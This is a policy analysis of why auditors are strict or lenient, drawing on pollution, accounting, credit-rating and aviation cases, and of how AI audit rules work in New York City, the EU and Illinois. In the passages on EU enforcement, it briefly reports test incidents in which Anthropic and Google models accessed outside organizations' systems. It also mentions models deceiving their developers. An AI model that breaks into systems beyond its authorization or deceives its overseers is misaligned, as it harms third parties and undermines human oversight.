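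The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator used its harshest measures (closure warnings and utility cutoffs) in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants slightly over it. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up.

### Which change made auditors honest

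The lottery assigned the four changes as a package, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Someone who wants governments to pay AI auditors can't cite Gujarat as proof that central payment works by itself.

Some evidence hints at the effects of the individual changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system too, apparently because they realized that rechecks could happen there.

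Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still skip the samples, or hand part of the money back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have to skimp on it. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest change might therefore improve audits very little.

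Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in who audits whom. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, the reform also included a set fee and rechecks by academics. J-PAL's account of the reform includes no results for the statewide system, so the measured benefits come from a two-year trial. Duflo and colleagues warn that these benefits could shrink over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the trial cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

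### What makes factory auditors strict or lenient

Many Western brands pay for inspections of the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. The audits looked for problems such as blocked fire exits, child labor and unpaid wages, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

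| Feature of the audit | Reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, rather than all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, rather than all male | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| The visit was unannounced | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

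These comparisons are between audits of the same supplier, so they don't simply reflect differences between good and bad factories. But nobody rechecked the factories, so the study measures how many violations auditors reported, not how many they missed. Who paid was also not randomly assigned. The auditing firm said in interviews that the brand nearly always decided who paid, and that the decision wasn't based on the factory's record.

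Who paid the auditor made much less difference here than the whole package did in Gujarat, possibly because the brand was still involved when the supplier paid. If the brand also picked the auditor, a strict auditor would have had less reason to worry about losing work. In that case, who chooses the auditor would matter more than who pays.

Short and Toffel also reviewed research on auditors of company accounts, regulatory programs and supply chains. According to Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, which summarizes their findings, auditors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client other services and when they face more competition. The finding about competition is awkward for AI policy, because the usual answer to the shortage of auditors is to attract more of them. That would shorten queues and lower fees, but it would also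 give developers more chances to find a lenient auditor.

### Enron, credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the Enron audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company. An Andersen partner who challenged the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

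Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The audited company still pays the auditor, but the act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors instead of its managers. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but the act does not require this.

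Credit ratings failed because clients could shop for a favorable one. Before 2008, banks that sold bundles of mortgages could show a planned deal to several rating agencies, then pay only for the rating they used. Moody's later downgraded most of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

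In 2008, the largest credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks for initial reviews, so a bank had to pay even if the opinion was unfavorable. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to deals, much as Gujarat's software assigns auditors to plants. The final law replaced that plan with a study. Companies still choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so nobody knows whether assignment would have worked for ratings.

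Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer's own staff check its product's safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorized Boeing employees to do much of the safety certification on its behalf. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and forbids managers to put undue pressure on them.

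Crashes are too rare for accident figures to show whether that law worked. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, so it doesn't directly test the new certification rules, but it suggests that the FAA was still not watching Boeing closely enough. An outside AI auditor who reads only the developer's own test results depends on the developer's staff much as the FAA depends on Boeing's.

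### Whether it helps to inspect the auditors

PCAOB inspectors check a selection of an audit firm's past audits to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. Some foreign governments did not let them inspect local firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States, which gave researchers a comparison group.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began.

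Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, report that when inspectors found more faults in audits of companies' internal controls, auditors gave more bad verdicts on those controls, and fees rose. The companies that received these verdicts included some whose accounts contained errors at the time, which is some evidence that auditors weren't just criticizing everyone out of nervousness.

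Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) found in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after public oversight of auditors began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

The frequency of inspection may matter too. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with many listed clients every year and others every three years. Among small and midsize audit firms, *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found that those inspected yearly had higher audit quality and charged higher fees.

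This research is weaker evidence than Gujarat's because none of it used a lottery and it relies on indirect signs of quality, but several different methods support the same conclusion. In these studies, the audited company still chose and paid its auditor, so inspection seems to help even when a legislature doesn't change that arrangement.

But an inspector's own figures can be hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a sharp fall in the number of faulty audits that PCAOB inspectors found at the four largest accounting firms. It estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the fall was random. The firms may have improved, or the PCAOB may have changed its methods or become more lenient. The PCAOB had issued a press release about the previous year's results but didn't explain the new ones. An overseer of AI auditors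 could avoid that doubt by publishing how it selects and grades the audits it inspects.

### Audits that depend on judgment

Auditors can measure pollution, though their readings may be wrong, but they can't directly measure the benefit of a carbon offset. An offset is a credit for emissions that a project claims to have prevented, for example by protecting a forest. The benefit of a forest project depends on how many trees people would have cut down without it. The project's developer chooses and pays the auditor.

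Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, studied 95 carbon offset projects that other researchers or the registry had found to be seriously overstated. They wanted to know whether a few bad auditors were responsible. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry, had validated at least one of these projects.

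Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that, from the 2,485 projects on its registry, Giles and Coglianese picked ones they knew to be overstated. The objection is fair if someone uses the 64% to estimate how often auditors make mistakes, since an auditor that rarely erred but checked many projects could still be in that group. But the figure makes it hard to blame the problem on a few rogue firms.

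These auditors may have been sincere. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles describes laboratory experiments in which researchers told auditors to imagine representing the seller in a made-up deal. The auditors leaned toward the seller's view, although no real client or money was involved. In another experiment, auditors had to explain their reasoning to a small panel, and their bias got worse. Rules against fraud would not catch this kind of error, and requiring auditors to explain their conclusions might not fix it.

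### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

The usual reply is that an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation. If customers stop believing its reports, companies will stop paying for them, so a sensible auditor will refuse to lie for any one client.

The Gujarat data allow a rare test of this argument. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges found. The head of the regulator said his agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad, yet the bad ones stayed in business.

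Still, a few auditors were accurate and seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more for an audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms the difference could be chance. Plants that hired more accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that fairly clean plants paid for a trusted auditor to prove this to the regulator, while dirty plants bought cheap, inaccurate reports.

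If AI works the same way, reputation will give careful developers access to auditors people trust. It will do much less to constrain careless developers, who can hire other auditors. A voluntary system might be enough for a bank that wants to identify a careful supplier, but the public also needs protection from companies that would avoid a strict auditor.

An auditor's reputation also suffers only if someone discovers its mistakes. Andersen, founded in 1913, lost nearly all its clients in 2002, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money. In carbon markets, four auditors approved a forest project in Zimbabwe that received up to 30 times the credits it deserved. According to Giles, all four are still auditing. Legal scholars Eckstein and Shapira likewise find that the outside firms that companies rely on for compliance are rarely held accountable when compliance fails.

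### How far this carries over to AI

Gujarat's system could work for hiring tools with few changes, because there are many vendors and a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratio from the same records. A city could collect a fixed fee from employers, assign auditors by lottery and have a second auditor recheck a fifth of the results. The second auditor would need the original applicant data, since a vendor that had altered its records could fool both auditors.

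Frontier models are a harder case because so few companies develop them. An auditor in Gujarat that lost one client could find another among hundreds of plants, but an auditor of frontier developers would struggle to replace one. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

But a lottery would have few qualified auditors to draw from, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year for complicated work of this kind. Longer assignments may lead to some underreporting, since returning auditors in the factory study reported 4% fewer violations, but that seems an acceptable drawback for an auditor who understands the systems.

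Rechecks would also be less conclusive, because two honest auditors could get very different figures for the same model, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A bonus for matching the recheck would then reward auditors for copying each other's method. Law professor Lesley McAllister, whose work Lawfare describes, warns that outside auditors become less reliable and less consistent when they have no objective standard to apply.

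Auditors could still be paid for accuracy on the parts of a frontier audit that have a right answer. A second auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it listed, whether the model it tested was the one it released, and whether the audit report left out a finding in the auditor's notes.

An overseer could also test auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for inspections secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the overseer could arrange for a few people at the developer to plant a harmless flaw in its monitoring software, then check whether the auditor reports it. This would test the auditor's skill as well as its honesty, and nobody would have to agree on what "safe" means. The test wouldn't catch an auditor that reported small planted flaws but kept quiet about a real one that could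 delay a release.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This would help most when an audit depends heavily on judgment, but a company that can replace its auditor next year would still have leverage over the auditor.

California's AB 1405 lets companies choose their auditors and provides for no routine rechecks, so it keeps much of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under the proposed ASSURE Act, the state would choose the evaluators. The evidence from Gujarat and the PCAOB suggests that the state should also recheck some of their work.

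## What binding audit rules have achieved so far

Most of the evidence on whether companies obey AI audit rules comes from New York City, because its law on hiring tools has been enforced the longest, since July 2023. The EU gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Illinois's audits start in 2028.

### How many New York employers published an audit

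New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have a yearly bias audit done, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants that software will assess them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers in October and November 2023 and looked for these audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
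|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

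About 5% of the employers had published an audit. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used hiring software and others may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover.

### How employers can put themselves outside the law

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, weighs the score more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people have reached.

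Whether a hospital must audit a hiring tool for bias can depend on how it uses the tool's scores. Suppose two hospitals buy the same scoring tool, so a nurse who applies to both gets the same score. The first hospital must audit the tool because it ranks nurses by their scores and interviews the top 20. The second doesn't have to, because its managers give the score the same weight as references and experience.

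Each employer decides for itself which description fits, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. When the researchers wrote to the employers in their sample, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The researchers call the result "null compliance". If an outsider can't find an audit, the employer may be breaking the law, may be exempt, or may not use such software, and they can't tell which. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

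This discretion weakened the law in two ways. An employer that expected a bad result could avoid the audit by giving the score slightly less weight, or claiming to. And because outsiders couldn't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that was exempt, an employer that ignored it had little reason to fear being caught.

Some employers stopped using the tools instead. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had become cautious. Dropping a tool protects applicants from any bias in it but leaves them with human reviewers, whom the city doesn't require anyone to audit.

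The law also puts the audit duty on the employer, which is the wrong company for some purposes. Most employers lease their tools, and the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere, so the employer must commission an audit of software it didn't write. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's model or training data.

### What the published audits contain

US regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the Cornell researchers collected were below 0.8.

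That could mean the tools were fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They couldn't establish why, and the employer didn't answer their questions.

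An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. A rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, though the city won't punish the employer for one. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for one continuing violation. A lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably consider it safer to publish nothing.

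For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, though the law would not cover all such software. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 to a 2024 report, though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

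The results in this larger collection were worse, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and a single low one is enough to count it toward the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation, which can greatly change the result.

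Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.8 for women. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the true ratio is 0.53. If it advanced those 50 women instead, the women's rate is 60% and the tool favors women.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, though neither the worst case nor the best case is likely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. Even 28% leaves far more uncertainty than an employer admits when it announces that its tool passed a bias audit.

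A few audits barely tested how the tool worked. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will show no bias however biased the tool is. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. If a hospital advances only the top 5% of scores and a shop advances the top half, the ratio for their combined applicants may not describe either one. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

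One auditor reported whether each tool had "passed", sometimes when data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have published only the audits that their tools passed.

The law produced some useful information. People outside these companies can now compare the results of 116 audits, and 11 auditors have some experience of doing them. But neither study could show whether applicants face less discrimination than before.

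### How the city enforced the law

The city relies mostly on complaints to enforce the audit requirement. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. To do that, an applicant has to know that the employer used a covered tool, and an employer that posts no notice has withheld that information. The city had received no complaints by September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began.

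In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks.

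*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the city received two complaints in two years. The city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17. The auditors also made 12 test calls to see what happened when someone tried to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes failures on the complaint line.

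The difference between one problem and 17 is more worrying than the shortage of complaints, because the city had already chosen these companies and looked at them. More complaints would bring more employers to the city's attention, but that won't help much if officials can't recognize a missing or defective audit when they check for one.

According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Employers that hid the most were therefore the hardest to catch, and publishing a sloppy audit carried more legal risk than publishing nothing.

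The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. That study may be useful, but officials can't use it to determine which employers need an audit today.

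A better rule would make every employer above a certain size declare each year whether it uses software to score applicants, and how. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. With both changes, officials could write to every employer that declared using such software but had not submitted an audit.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor in the EU

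The EU's AI Act instead puts the duty on the hiring tool's vendor, which must complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool. The vendor must also meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, whereas New York only requires the employer to publish its ratios. But for most high-risk systems, the vendor does the assessment itself.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
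|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring or public benefits | The vendor | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric software, such as face recognition, where the vendor has fully applied the EU's official technical standards | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric software where those standards don't exist or the vendor hasn't fully applied them | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
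| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

For the hiring tool, the vendor checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act and signs a declaration that the tool complies. A hospital that buys the tool can rely on this declaration more than on marketing because it is legally binding, but no outsider has checked it. If the declaration is false, the vendor can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

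The Act mostly closes the gap in New York's law. A vendor can claim an exemption for a system on the high-risk list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as software that scores nurses on their likely performance almost certainly does. The duty also doesn't depend on how much weight a hospital gives the score.

None of this has been tested, because the rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply to hiring tools on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, delayed that date by 16 months. It also delayed the rules for AI in already regulated products by a year.

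The delay lends some support to the software industry's argument that standards should come before mandates. The EU passed the Act in 2024 without detailed technical standards, and they still weren't ready when companies were supposed to comply. But the EU postponed the date without dropping the requirement, and if a legislature waits until every standard is finished, the people writing them have no deadline.

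### Outside evaluations of general-purpose models in the EU

Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release, and the Act itself doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

Outside evaluations come from the code of practice, the voluntary document that Meta refused to sign. Developers that signed its safety chapter agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each serious risk they identify, with two main exceptions:

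- The developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model it has already assessed.
- It can also go without one if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception makes sense for a minor update, since repeating the same tests would reveal little. But the developer makes the comparison, so it partly decides whether an outsider will check its work, as employers do in New York. Unlike those employers, who don't have to explain their decision to anyone, the developer has to justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

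How often developers can use the second exception depends on what "qualified" means. The European Commission was still developing requirements for the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators, so it invited experts to a workshop on them. If it sets very high requirements while the profession is small, more developers will be able to say truthfully that they found nobody. Low requirements will make evaluators easy to find but their evaluations less useful.

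A developer may also ignore the code and show in some other way that it complies with the Act, so refusing an outside evaluation is not automatically illegal in the EU.

Refusing the Commission is much riskier. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, so it can stop a dangerous model, but only after release.

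The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reproduces the procedure, which has been in force since August 10. The procedure covers how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts to help evaluate it. Under the same procedure, a company facing a fine may see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings.

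As in Gujarat's reformed pollution audits, the audited company doesn't choose the independent experts who evaluate its model for the Commission. But the Commission uses these experts only when it decides to evaluate a model, so they don't provide a regular audit.

The Commission will have to be selective, because its staff could examine a few models closely but couldn't check every update from every developer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

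### Where EU action on OpenAI and Anthropic stands

The Commission first used its powers on August 24, 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers in the EU, describes supervision until then as "very cooperative". Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the Commission didn't name the companies.

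In October, attention turned to the summer's hacking incidents, including the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient.

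This is the clearest sign so far that binding powers make a difference. Before August, a developer that sent incomplete answers could decline to send more. Now the Commission can demand the missing information, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

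As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had neither opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic nor fined them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

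The case could fail because the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some legal experts doubt that the Commission's powers cover it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported similar doubts in September, days after Google said that one of its models had entered three companies' systems during a test.

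If the exemption covers these incidents, the Act has a serious gap. A model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the Medicare portal breach in Australia showed. A developer could comply with the Act while its unreleased models attacked other people's computers. The victims would have to rely on ordinary hacking and negligence laws.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law's yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028. A developer that crosses the law's $500 million revenue threshold after that date will have 90 days to hire an auditor.

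Whether the law applies depends on the computing power used to train a model and the company's revenue. This avoids New York's worst problem, because a developer can't escape the audit by describing its product differently, and outsiders can usually work out which companies the law covers.

Latham & Watkins describe the rules for the audit:

| Question | Rule in SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Who may be the auditor? | Someone with "demonstrated competence" and access to experts on frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee |
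| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law |
| What must the report cover? | Compliance, any material departures and the reasons for them, internal controls, methods, and the auditors' conflicts of interest |
| Who signs it? | The lead auditor, who certifies the results |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
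| How long must the developer keep the full report? | While it deploys a frontier model, plus five years |

The auditor assesses only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

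Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test for one model to meet a deadline. The auditor should report this as a material departure, explain it and recommend a remedy. If the developer promises only to "consider" such tests, it may be able to skip them all and still pass the audit.

The word "substantially" also leaves some room for the auditor's judgment. One auditor might regard a single skipped test as a minor lapse in an otherwise good year, while another might consider it the most important test of the year. Readers could compare their reasoning unless the developer redacted it.

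Redaction may be the weakest part of the law. The developer prepares the redacted version, and Latham & Watkins note that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. Officials may have to start an investigation to see the redacted text, which they would not have had to do under California's vetoed SB 1047, though the law at least requires the developer to keep the full report.

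The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" could also leave auditors with little to report. A developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours if it causes death or injury. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would probably count only if it caused a catastrophe, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of one. An auditor could learn of a breach like the one at Hugging Face and correctly conclude that the developer had no duty to report it.

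Illinois covers some of what the EU may miss. Large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An auditor can check whether they did, even for an unreleased model.

An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a release, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a second report describing the same failure would make it easier for the attorney general to win a lawsuit.

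No developer has had to complete an audit yet, so nobody can say how well this works. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits. A federal rule could also replace the state's, since the law accepts compliance with federal requirements that the emergency management agency considers substantially equivalent. A federal guidance document could qualify, even without an act of Congress.

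### What refusal costs under each rule

For a company at Illinois's revenue threshold, the maximum fines equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for each later one. The law mainly concerns much larger companies, so the table also shows a hypothetical developer or employer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Rule | Largest penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
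|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | $547,500 a year for one continuing violation | 0.11% | 0.003% |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 3% | 3%, or $600 million |

The larger developer would take in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's maximum penalty for that company is 200 times as high as Illinois's and, unlike Illinois's, rises as the company grows.

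In Illinois, a developer still wouldn't save money by refusing audits just to avoid the auditor's bill. Refusing for five years and paying the maximum penalty each time would cost $13 million, assuming that each year counted as one violation. Five limited audits would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, at the $300,000 to $600,000 each that Brundage and colleagues estimate.

The fines look too small once the other costs of an audit are included. In the earlier invented example, a yearly audit that delayed no release left the developer $6 million worse off on average, mostly because a bad finding might harm it in court or with customers, so it would rather pay $3 million a year in fines than let an honest auditor in.

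How courts count violations could change this. A developer that refuses an audit also fails to publish a summary and to send the state a report. If a judge treated these as three violations, the maximum penalty for the first year would be $7 million instead of $1 million, enough to change the decision in the example. No court has had to decide this yet.

Reputation adds more pressure in Illinois than in New York, where customers can infer almost nothing from a missing audit. Only a handful of companies meet the Illinois threshold, and each must post a summary on its website, so journalists and competitors would quickly notice a missing one. Banks and hospitals would ask about a missing summary before signing a contract. Refusing an audit would especially embarrass OpenAI and Anthropic because both supported the law.

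The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. A New York employer with a 1% chance of paying the full $547,500 would expect to lose only about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit. A large developer that refused an audit in Illinois would almost certainly be caught, but the attorney general would still have to decide to sue.

In the EU, the threat of penalties is strongest when the Commission asks for something specific. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that refused access to a model would risk up to $600 million and possibly its European sales. It would probably cooperate, even if its lawyers disputed the request. A developer that the Commission never contacts faces much less pressure, and a 36-person unit can't contact every developer often.

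A large developer is therefore least likely to resist these rules by openly refusing to comply. In Illinois, it can write an undemanding framework, hire a sympathetic auditor and redact most of the report, all without paying a fine.

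## Government purchasing as a way to require audits

A government can also require an audit as a condition of purchase. It doesn't have to set up a new regulator or prove a violation in court, because a vendor that refuses loses the sale. The US federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, so refusing would be expensive for many companies.

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor earns $20,000 a year in profit from each hospital, and an audit costs $100,000. If only one state hospital insists on a yearly audit, the vendor will give up that hospital. If ten insist, refusing would cost the vendor $200,000 a year, so it will pay for the audit. This works only if all ten accept the same report. If each wants its own audit, the vendor would again have to pay $100,000 to keep $20,000.

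The federal government has relied on purchase conditions for cybersecurity since long before it bought language models, with mixed results.

### Defense contractors' word for their own security

The Pentagon gives its suppliers sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. Since the end of 2017, suppliers that hold this information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company promised to meet them by signing the contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked.

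In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some let staff log in with only a password, and some had not fixed known software flaws. In 2023, the inspector general reviewed five audits and also faulted the Pentagon's contracting officials for repeatedly failing to verify that contractors complied.

From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves and enter the result in a Pentagon database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

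A score is easier to check than a promise, but contractors still score themselves. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database for almost another year and corrected it only after the government subpoenaed the company. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

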